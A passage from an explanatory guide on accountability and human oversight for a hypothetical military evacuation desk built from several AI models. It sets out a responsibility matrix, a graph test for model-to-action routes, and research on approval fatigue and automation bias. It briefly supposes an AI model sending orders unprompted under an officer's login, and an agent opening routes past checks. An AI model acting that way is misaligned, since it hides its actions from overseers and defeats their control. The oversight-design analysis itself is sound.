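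Some of these rules would apply to an American evacuation desk. The White House memorandum requires every AI technology in the national security agencies to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor the system's operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. Nobody at the desk monitors the queue, so the delay branch would have trouble meeting that definition. A diagram could show the problem, but the headquarters would still have to put someone in charge of the queue and give that person a way to move a casualty out of it.

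### Britain's JSP 936

A British evacuation desk would fall directly under the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. As a joint service publication, it sets rules across the ministry and the armed forces. It covers digital systems as well as robots and autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*. M3 would therefore need attention even though nobody at the desk fires a weapon.

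JSP 936 builds on ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) summarises one of them as a requirement that people "must" clearly establish human responsibility for AI systems. Burges Salmon describes the corresponding rule in JSP 936 as clear human accountability for the AI's outcomes. The other principles concern effects on people, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability. JSP 936 also gives guidance on governance, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life, according to the entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

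A diagram could contribute most to the requirement on responsibility. An organisation chart with an "answers for" relation from the senior medical officer to "set urgency" would make the responsibility clear to any reader. But the chart could only record a responsibility that the officer had already accepted from someone with the power to assign it. A diagram would contribute little to the requirement on reliability, which needs test results, and could not show by itself whether the medical staff understand M3. So a diagram alone could not satisfy JSP 936 either.

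Each of the ministry's major organisations now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. That officer could reasonably ask why nobody has authority over delays at the desk. But overseeing compliance for a whole organisation is a different job from deciding how long a casualty may wait, so the architect should not fill the gap at A2 with the officer unless the ministry has assigned them that decision.

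## Building a matrix that traces each action to a person

The headquarters now has decision records, several sets of views and a contract for M3. Anyone investigating a delayed evacuation would have to read all of them to find out who could have stopped it. One table could hold this information, and DoDAF's SV-5a has a suitable layout, but it records which software supports an activity, not who may decide.

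The matrix below adapts that layout. It is an illustration, and no framework or standard prescribes it.

### Filling in the matrix

Each row is a consequential action rather than an activity. To find the rows, the architect lists everything that leaves the desk and affects someone, then works out, for each decision, what happens to the casualty if the answer is no or if no answer comes. Take-off (A1) and the delay (A2) are both easy to find this way. A proposal that P3 rejects or allows to lapse also leaves a casualty waiting, so a full matrix would need a row for that too. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, likewise accept that people can be responsible for omissions as well as decisions and actions.

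The architect then fills in six columns for each row:

1. Trace the action backwards and list every model output that feeds it, however early.
2. Name each post that can stop or change the action, and say exactly what that post can affect. Leave out software that can block it.
3. Cite the order or regulation that gives each post this power.
4. Write down what happens if the post does not respond.
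5. Name the log entry that would prove somebody made a decision.
6. Name one owner, who answers for the whole row.

Here are both rows for the desk, assuming that standing orders cover P2 and P4.

| Action | Model outputs that feed it | Who can stop or change it | Source of authority | Default on silence | Log that would prove a decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: aircraft takes off | M1's transcript, M2's form, M3's rating, M4's proposal, M5's order | P2, by correcting the form; P3, by rejecting the proposal; P4, by refusing to fly | Commander's written order for P3; standing orders for P2 and P4 | P2: the form goes to M3. P3: the proposal lapses. P4: the aircraft stays on the ground | P3's answer, stored with the exact proposal; P4's acceptance | Headquarters commander |
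| A2: evacuation delayed | M1's transcript, M2's form, M3's rating | P2, by correcting the form; nobody after M3 | Standing orders for P2; none after M3 | The casualty waits | None; the queue logs an arrival | Not settled |

The architect should fill every cell, even if the entry is "nobody" or "not settled", because a blank in the SV-5a can have more than one meaning. A commander can act on either entry, however uncomfortable it is. The matrix also needs a date. The Department of Defense tells architects to date any SV-5a that shows the status of each function, so that readers can tell when it is old. At the desk, the version numbers of the five models should go next to the date.

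The row for A2 includes the words "nobody after M3" because a reader who saw only "P2" in the cell would think that the watch officer could prevent any delay.

### What the log has to prove

The log column may be the hardest to fill in honestly, even though it looks like clerical work. When a case joins the queue at 03:14 with a low rating, the system can accurately record the time, case number and rating even if no person decided anything.

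Software developers have a similar problem now that AI agents write code for people to approve. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) contains the closest existing equivalent to this matrix. The study examined 121 archived documents on four coding tools, including the providers' terms and the controls on the platforms where the code is kept. It mapped nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the code, against five things: who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

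The providers' terms generally make the user responsible for the output, and some require the user to check it. In the documents that Farrag and Saber collected, no record shows that the user did so. An approval proves that a party with authority performed an action that the platform stores as "approval", but not what that party understood. Farrag and Saber studied published documents, not developers' behaviour. Claims that something is absent are easy to refute, and other readers refuted five of the eight that Farrag and Saber made, but the revised paper keeps the finding that no record shows the user's check.

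Some logs don't even show whether a person or an agent acted. GitHub Copilot's code changes name the agent as author and the person as co-author, but Claude Code posts review replies under the person's own account, and only a label in the text shows that the agent wrote them. If M5 sent its orders under P3's login, an investigator could mistake an order M5 sent unprompted for P3's decision.

The log must also identify which proposal P3 approved, because M4 may replace a proposal while P3 is reading it. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) distinguishes labels such as version numbers, which can stay the same when the thing they name changes, from identifiers that a computer calculates from the content, which change whenever the content does. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and running AI. None recorded, by default, a calculated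 identifier for everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, such as the model version, its instructions and its tools, though 16 of the 27 AI platforms recorded a fixed version number for it. The headquarters should therefore expect to ask for calculated identifiers, and P3's log entry should contain one for the proposal, as well as the time and the model versions.

Even that entry would not show whether P3 thought about the proposal. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, point out that an approval leaves the same record whether the approver inspected the work or only glanced at some automated checks. Recording which reports P3 opened would give slightly better evidence, although people can open documents without reading them.

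### Why each row has one owner

P3 answers for approving or rejecting a flight, but cannot retrain M1 or change the boundary between low and medium urgency. Somebody also has to answer for how the steps fit together. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility across several teams or levels of an organisation dilutes accountability until no single actor is answerable. For example, if A2 had two owners, each could assume the other was watching the queue.

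*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) makes a similar concern a system requirement. An enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to "an identifiable person, or role-holder" in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. In its proposed architecture, each component, human or machine, reports to one superior and has an *authorised power*, meaning the actions it may take without referring to that superior. For example, M3 might be free to give a high rating but have to refer every low one to a medical officer.

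It is also more realistic for a person to own a row than every case in it. Romanchuk and Bondar define a *responsibility vacuum* as a decision that takes effect although nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They argue that when decisions arrive faster than people can examine them, an organisation should assign ownership of a batch or a whole system. Their argument is conceptual, with schematic examples and no measurements, but it fits A2 well. One officer could own the queue's rules and have the power to change them, even on a busy night when several hundred queued cases are too many for any officer to own properly.

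### Testing whether a model can get past everyone

An architect who fills in the matrix by hand could miss a route from a model to an action, especially in a system with dozens of models. A tool can search for these routes if the architect describes the desk as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each person, model and action is a point, and an arrow means that something passes from one point to the next.

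```
P1 → M1 → M2 → P2 → M3 → A2
                    M3 → M4 → P3 → M5 → P4 → A1
```

An action is *reachable* from a model if a route leads from the model to the action along the direction of the arrows. A *separating set* is a group of points whose removal leaves no such route. The test checks whether the people who can intervene form a separating set between the models and each action, meaning that every route passes through at least one of them. Like the matrix, the test is an illustration and not an established standard.

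1. Label every point as a person, a model, an action or other equipment.
2. Delete every person who can stop or change what passes through, along with the arrows in and out.
3. Starting from each model, follow the remaining arrows as far as they lead.
4. List every action reached, with the route.

A computer has to follow each arrow at most once per starting model, so the search is quick even for a large system.

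At the desk, the tool deletes P2, P3 and P4. No arrow now leads to A1, so none of the five models can reach take-off. M1 and M2 can no longer reach M3. But the arrow from M3 to A2 remains, so nobody can stop a wrongly low urgency rating from delaying an evacuation.

Repeating the test is useful, this time deleting only the people whose inaction stops the process. These are P3 and P4, because a proposal lapses without P3 and an aircraft does not fly without P4. P2 stays in the graph because an unchecked form still goes to M3. Take-off is still cut off, but paths lead from M1, M2 and M3 to the delay. If the watch officer is away from the desk, an error in the transcript can therefore put a casualty in the queue without anyone intervening.

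The graph also shows how many people could catch each error on the launch branch. A mistake by M1 must pass P2, P3 and P4 before it can affect take-off, while a mistake by M4 must pass only P3 and P4. If M5 sends the wrong order, only P4 can stop it. The headquarters might reasonably decide to send P3 a copy of each order before P4 acts on it. But unless P3 had time and a way to cancel the order, the copy would add an arrow to the graph without adding a veto point.

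*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes earlier work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on *decision provenance*, which traces the inputs to a decision and its later effects across technical and organisational boundaries. The deletion test covers only where people are involved along the way.

### How to read the result

A missing arrow in the graph could let a dangerous system pass, so arrows should show everywhere the software allows an output to go, even if standing orders forbid it. Suppose engineers connect M4 directly to M5 so that M5 can load routes in advance. If M5 could act on a route without P3's approval, the architect must draw an arrow from M4 to M5 that bypasses P3.

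Labelling each approver correctly as a person or as software matters just as much. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation for Cursor, a coding tool, describes a feature that approves code changes below a risk level that a person has set once. The platform stores the result as an approval, just as it would for a person. An architect who built a graph from those records might label the approver as a person and delete it, but it has to stay in the graph as software because software made the judgement.

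The architect should also draw one point for each decision, not one for each officer. If P3 covers for P2 one night, their two decisions still control different things.

The test can compare possible repairs to the delay branch.

| Change at the desk | Can M3 still reach the delay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty medical officer sees only the cases that M3 is unsure about | Yes | Confident low ratings still go straight to the queue |
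| Duty medical officer must approve every low rating | No | Every route to the queue passes through the officer |
| Senior medical officer sets the urgency boundary in advance | Yes | The officer acts before M3, and not between M3 and the queue |
| No case may wait more than twenty minutes without a person's approval | Yes for a short delay, no for a longer one | The person controls only what happens after twenty minutes |

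For the last repair, the architect has to draw the short and long delays as separate actions. This is useful in itself because the headquarters must then state how long a delay it will accept without asking anyone.

A design that fails the test is not necessarily wrong, because the test counts only people who can intervene after a model has produced its output. A commander could still prefer to rely on control in advance and accept a twenty-minute wait. If the commander accepts the open route, the matrix should record the reason and the owner's name.

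Passing the test proves even less, because it shows that a person is in the right position but not whether that person can use the veto, which only trials can show. P2, for example, separates M1 from the delay when the tool deletes all three officers, yet P2 let the misheard call through. The test also covers one fixed graph, so the result can go out of date if an agent opens new routes while running.

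### RACI charts, responsibility models and Kroll's traceability

Many organisations already use a simpler table, the *RACI chart*. It lists tasks against people and marks each person as responsible (they do the work), accountable (they answer for it), consulted beforehand, or informed. By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person, and the single owner in the matrix comes from the same idea. For "approve launch", P3 would be responsible, the headquarters commander accountable and P4 informed.

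A RACI chart is quick to draw, and staff usually know how to read it. But its four letters do not cover the power to stop something, so P4's "I" (informed) could equally belong to a clerk who files the order. Some versions help by adding letters for checking and signing off, but none of these letters shows what happens when a person does not answer. Like the Human View, a RACI chart that lists only the tasks staff perform would leave out "set urgency", and so would not show the gap at A2.

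*Responsibility modelling* is more detailed. Russell Lock, Tim Storer, Ian Sommerville and Gordon Baxter developed a notation for the duties of people who operate critical systems, and Ryan and colleagues at the University of York adapted it for AI. Their diagrams connect actors, which may include AI systems, to the things they are responsible for and to the data or tools involved. Each link states whether the responsibility is role-based, causal, legal or moral. This distinction matters a great deal for A2 because M3 could be a cause of the delay, but it is not a legal person or a moral agent, so no one could hold it liable or blame it.

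Ryan and colleagues test their method on the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Their model links the driving system's late warning to the safety driver's late reaction, and links Uber's inadequate risk analysis to the system's poor performance. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber settled the family's civil claim, so no court ruled on the company's civil liability. Ryan and colleagues worry that operators become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for outputs they did not create and may not have understood.

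The method includes prompts for a team to consider whether each responsibility might be missing, overloaded, duplicated, late, insufficient, incorrect or assigned to the wrong actor. When Ryan and colleagues applied the prompts to a tool that predicts complications of diabetes, several of the remedies depended on the clinician, who could end up with more work and more of the risk. The same could happen to P2 if the headquarters addressed every weakness in M1 and M2 by adding another check by the watch officer.

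These prompts would work well for reviewing the matrix. With the diagrams, a reviewer can also trace a problem back to training data, which the matrix does not allow, but the diagrams become crowded quickly and have no fixed place to record what happens by default when no one responds. Experts have reviewed the method, but Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to show that it helps people find and fix real safety problems.

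*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets a more demanding standard than any of these tables. In systems engineering, traceability can mean only that items such as requirements and tests can be linked. For Kroll, it requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll derived requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps.

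By that standard, the matrix is unfinished. The row for A2 shows that low ratings lead to the queue, but not why the boundary between low and medium urgency was set where it is, or what the medical staff expected to happen to the casualties just below it. The architect could attach the decision record for the boundary, a description of M3's training data and the reasons for each change. The row would then direct readers to the explanation, which is probably as much as a table can do.

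### When every part belongs to someone else

A critic could object that the matrix and the graph leave the cause of the problem in place, because they divide the desk into named parts, and people who work on separate parts tend to feel responsible only for their own.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recounts her observation that groups usually build computer systems and may use components that other organisations wrote. She also noticed that software vendors claimed strong property rights over their products while denying responsibility for the harm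 they did.

*Modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts, makes this worse because it lets an engineer use a component without knowing how it works inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI and found that they readily acknowledged possible harms but nearly always saw dealing with them as someone else's job. One compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, placed final responsibility with the client who deploys the service. Yet a technical lead much closer to the users, at a company that makes virtual-reality products for defence clients, was glad that programme managers kept the engineers away from customers.

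Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, but they make it easy to imagine an inquiry at the evacuation desk. M1's supplier would say that its job is to transcribe radio calls and that it knows nothing about triage. M3's supplier would say that the rating was correct for the form it received. The headquarters would say that it had bought tested products.

Cobbe and colleagues add that the companies that supply the parts of an AI system now often keep control of them. A customer sends data to a provider's computers and receives an answer, and the provider can change the model that produces it. Each organisation also has an *accountability horizon*, a point in the chain beyond which it cannot see. It generally knows the companies it deals with directly and perhaps the ones they deal with, but often nothing further. If M3's supplier rents its underlying model from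 a cloud company, the matrix will trace the action no further than "M3's rating".

### What an owner and a contract can fix

Giving each row an owner is a reasonable answer to part of this problem. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did no work on responsible AI because nobody had set aside time for it or told them to worry about it. At the desk, the owner of A2 would have written responsibility for that work, including a duty to look beyond each supplier's own product.

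*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using AI may not know about risks from its supply chain. A supplier may not disclose a risk it knows about, may not know that it has created one, or may have made a component that is risky only in combination with others. The owner can do most about the risks from combining components, because the boundary contract already requires a test of M1, M2 and M3 together, which no single supplier is well placed to run.

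The owner cannot do much about secrecy without a contract. For A2, the contract with M3's supplier could require it to:

- announce any change to M3, or to a model underneath it, and let the owner refuse the change
- report failures that other customers have found
- include the exact model version with every rating
- put the same duties on its own suppliers

These duties would move the accountability horizon a step or two further away, but buyers will have to negotiate for them. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that, under the providers' terms of service it examined, users own the output and are responsible for it, however much an agent did on its own. Cobbe and colleagues note that large providers often offer "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw a service. A defence ministry may have enough buying power to insist on better terms,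 but a small ambulance service probably does not. A buyer who cannot get them should assume that M3 may change without warning, and should either put a person after it or be ready to switch it off.

Risks that the supplier doesn't know about are harder to manage because the supplier can't disclose them. The owner can only watch for them, for instance by having a medical officer examine a random sample of queued cases each week.

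Putting a single name in the last column may also be unfair, because that person is convenient to blame. The owner of A2 could become a liability sink just as easily as the watch officer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. On that view, the owner has to explain the delay and fix the process, but a supplier that concealed a fault is still responsible for concealing it.

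The senior medical officer seems the right owner of A2 if the commander also gives the officer the power to refuse a new version of M3, take M3 out of service and send low-urgency cases to a person instead. Without those powers, "not settled" would be a more accurate entry than the officer's name.

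## Testing whether a veto point can work

In the graph test, no model can reach take-off once P3 is deleted. The test therefore treats P3 as stopping every bad launch, but a real officer would stop only some of them. The headquarters can estimate how many with simple arithmetic and then check the estimate with trials.

### What a person needs to use a veto

To use a veto, a person needs the time and information to check the case, the competence to judge it, the power to stop the process, and the freedom to use that power. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* adopts a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who add that the person must want to reduce the risk.

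Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. P3 cannot catch an error in the medic's transcript without seeing the transcript, however much time P3 has. P2 may have the time and the form but not know that M1 tends to drop short words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that the system is known to get wrong. For P2, these would include the call about the casualty who was "not breathing well".

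An overseer may also lack the power to change anything. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Freedom is the hardest condition to see in a diagram. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. An accurate process diagram of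 either scheme would have included a human check. At the desk, a commander who praised quick launches and questioned every rejected flight could have the same effect on P3.

### How many errors P3 would stop

The figures in this example are invented. On an ordinary shift, P2 checks up to twenty forms an hour. Suppose a major attack brings in many urgent cases and the headquarters calls in more watch officers, but P3 still works alone. Thirty proposals an hour now reach P3, and each takes three minutes to check.

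The sum shows a mistake in P3's decision record, which allows two minutes per proposal when the check takes three. Assume that the commander extends the limit to ten minutes.

Thirty checks would take ninety minutes, so P3 can check at most twenty proposals an hour, or two thirds. Suppose P3 notices 60 per cent of the errors in those, and acts on 90 per cent of the errors noticed. If errors are equally common in the proposals that P3 does not reach, the share of all errors that P3 stops is:

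2/3 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.36

Of every 100 errors, P3 stops 36. About 33 are in proposals that P3 never checks, 27 are in proposals that P3 checks without noticing the error, and P3 notices the other 4 but does nothing about them.

At this load, P3 leaves a third of the proposals unchecked, and neither default for handling them is safe. Suppose three of the thirty proposals are wrong, including one of the ten that P3 does not reach. If unanswered proposals go ahead, the wrong one launches with the other nine. If they lapse, as P3's record specifies, the wrong one does not launch, and the share of bad launches prevented rises to 69 per cent. But nine sound proposals also lapse, and nine casualties wait because P3 was busy.

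The same formula shows which changes would help most.

| Change | Errors that P3 stops |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A second launch authority, so that every proposal gets a check | 54% |
| Better information, so that P3 notices 80% of errors | 48% |
| P3 acts on every error noticed | 40% |
| P3 rushes through all thirty in two minutes each and notices only 30% of errors | 27% |
| Pressure from above, so that P3 acts on only 30% of the errors noticed | 12% |

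Rushing would be an improvement only if P3 still noticed more than 40 per cent of errors. The 60 per cent is also an average, and the rate probably differs greatly between kinds of error. P3 might notice nearly every route through a thunderstorm but no errors that began in the transcript.

The default at one veto point can create work at the next. Suppose the headquarters requires a duty medical officer to approve every low rating, a change that would pass the graph test. On an ordinary shift, M3 might give eighteen low ratings an hour. If each takes five minutes to review, the officer can review only twelve an hour. Under the contract for M3, a case that gets no answer goes to M4 as urgent, so the other six would reach the planner and then P3 every hour.

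### What happens if the person gets tired

The formula treats P3 as equally alert all night. In the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*, Singh and Szajnfarber simulate what could happen when people get tired. In their invented minefield, a drone scans the roads, a person or an AI judges whether each road is clear, and a ground vehicle drives the chosen route. The vehicle survives if it hits a mine, but the clearance work takes an hour.

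The study compared 21 arrangements, made by combining seven ways of judging the roads with three ways of choosing a detour. It used six maps, ranging from five by five junctions to fifteen by fifteen, with mines on a quarter of the roads. The simulation ran 5,000 times for each environment.

The arrangement closest to P3's is the "human approver". The AI judges a road and reports its confidence. The person accepts the judgement if the confidence is high enough and otherwise redoes the work. On the small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. As the maps grew, the human approver did worse, as did a person working without AI, but AI working alone did not. An arrangement that gave some kinds of terrain to the person and the rest to the AI also did fairly well on larger maps, but it lost that advantage on maps with only one kind of terrain.

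Singh and Szajnfarber assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people. In the simulation, each decision reduced the person's accuracy by about 0.5 per cent, up to a limit of 35 per cent, and made the person slightly more willing to accept the AI's answer. They also chose the starting accuracy of the people and the AI. The headquarters therefore cannot use the results to predict when P3 will start making mistakes. The results do show that the same fatigue can do more damage in one arrangement than in another. Fatigue is a particular problem for approvers because they judge less well when tired and also rely more on the AI's judgement.

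Some of the other assumptions were generous. The AI's confidence always matched its accuracy, whereas M3 could be confident and wrong. The simulated person never slowed down or left the room. Singh and Szajnfarber warn that real systems may need extra staff for a surge, and cite the driverless taxi company Waymo. It has fewer remote helpers than cars, which normally works well, but a power cut in San Francisco stalled many cars at once. P3 has no deputy at night, so has the same problem on a smaller scale.

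### Experiments on people checking AI

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers notice a coding agent's mistakes. The study gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

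Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not prove that more time would have helped them catch more defects, because fixing a defect also takes time. Skill seemed to matter, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold for launch decisions, the headquarters should choose a launch authority for knowledge of flying and threats rather than familiarity with AI.

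An obvious failure made programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Judging by these small samples, an alarming exercise at the start of a shift would probably not keep P3 alert until morning. Feedback may help more. After three tasks the programmers saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the next three, though practice could explain part of the rise.

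Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed twenty hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, that group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

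Long experience in the job offers more protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong, so the results may not carry over to a tool with a different error rate.

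An expert could check these errors against a right answer, but bias is harder to spot in a single case. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. According to EDPS, about 1,400 professionals took part, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If M3 rated one nationality's soldiers as less urgent, an officer who saw one form at a time would probably not notice.

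There is also evidence that oversight can work. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with the medical language model AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented findings, in 6.5 per cent of its responses, though this figure may leave out hallucinations that they missed. They identified hallucinations most of the time, and the combination of model and cardiologist led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists had specialist knowledge and could question the model, which often corrected itself, whereas P3 cannot question M4.

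It would be a mistake to enter any of these catch rates for P3. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research has only begun to look at how people oversee AI in real work. The experiments still give the headquarters good reason to doubt an assumed 60 per cent until it has tested its own officers.

### How often people approve what a coding agent asks

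Some of the best figures from everyday work come from coding agents, which can ask for permission before they run a command, much as M4 asks P3 to approve a flight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier reported a company figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

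Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, which is more telling, although a plan gives people more to disagree with and rejecting one may only mean that the user prefers a different approach. People still seem to engage more with an occasional large decision than with a constant stream of small ones.

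Anthropic also ran a direct test, in which a research firm showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after fifty or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so adding people to the checker would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about sixteen. The headquarters should therefore not assume that each extra officer or checker will stop its usual share of whatever gets past the others, because some errors are hard for all of them to catch.

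Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command would not have damaged anything of theirs. Even so, a fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a serious warning for anyone who plans to have an officer approve hundreds of proposals a night.

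At the desk, an automatic checker could reduce P3's load by rejecting proposals that break a fixed rule, such as a route through closed airspace. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the infrastructure that runs live services. A launch seems closer to such a change than to an ordinary command.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

A weak check could be worse than no check if it leads an organisation to use a system it would otherwise reject. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

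Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Requiring oversight then gives everyone a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the people who operate it.

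One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a false match by a facial recognition system. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers. Something similar could happen at the evacuation desk if the headquarters praised M4 for planning faster than any human and then, after a bad flight, pointed out that P3 had approved the plan.

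Green would keep people involved in decisions, but an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the system. A military headquarters may be unable to publish such a report, but could give it to a reviewer outside the chain of command that wants to buy M4.

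EDPS accepts much of this diagnosis and agrees that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. It proposes improving oversight through measures such as sufficient time for review and protection for people who override the system, and treats oversight as one safeguard among several. The cardiology trial is a stronger reply, because it found that specialists could catch most of a model's mistakes. Green also accepts that oversight could be improved somewhat. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. For example, P3 could read the weather and threat reports and decide whether any flight should go before opening M4's proposal.

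Green also argues that even perfect checking would make an unjust system easier to defend. This matters less at the evacuation desk, where few people would object to collecting the wounded, than in predictive policing, where critics object to the purpose as well as the errors. The point about weak checking still applies at the desk. The headquarters should decide whether M4 is good enough by assuming that P3 stops 36 per cent of its errors, or whatever share a trial shows, rather than all of them.

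### Separating the architecture from the process

An architecture document can easily give the false security that Green describes, because it shows that a check exists but not how well anyone performs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around this difference, separating the oversight architecture from the oversight process. The architecture is static and covers the task, the AI system, its users, its overseers, their tools, and the organisation's rules. The process takes place over time, as the overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. Each intervention changes the system, so the overseers then have to monitor the result.

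To monitor a system, a person must have the information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. At the desk, M4's proposal could include a warning about ice in small type at the bottom of the screen. The information would be available, but P3 might miss it. Or P3 might read it and not know that this aircraft cannot fly in ice. Each failure needs a different remedy, so a trial that records only "error missed" is not much help to whoever has to fix the desk.

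Intervention depends on the person's capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and on whether the action is feasible at that moment. P3 may have the authority to reject a proposal but be unable to stop it in time because the rejection takes forty seconds to reach M5.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Here is how they could apply to the desk.

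| Layer | Monitoring | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | P3 reads each proposal | Rejects the flight |
| Systemic | Senior medical officer reviews a weekly sample of queued cases | Changes the urgency boundary or withdraws M3 |
| Compliance | An inspector checks that the weekly reviews take place | Orders the headquarters to carry them out |

The systemic layer could catch bias that an officer would miss in single cases, because it covers many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI models interact, and that such systems may need limits set before use. This is a good reason for the maximum waiting time at A2, which does not rely on anyone noticing a wrong rating.

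They turned the framework into a form and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the form revealed that two overseers shared a duty and that each might leave it to the other. The exercise shows that the form can prompt useful questions, but not that completing it will reduce an organisation's accidents. They define oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the headquarters has to measure whether it does.

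### What to measure at each veto point

Every veto point in the matrix should come with a few measurements. These are for P3.

| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Proposals per hour in the busiest hour | More than P3 can check |
| Time per decision | Time from opening the proposal to answering, for each case | Many answers faster than anyone could read the screen |
| Unanswered cases | Share of proposals that reach the time limit | Any steady rise |
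| Override rate | Share of proposals that P3 rejects | A sudden change, or large differences between officers |
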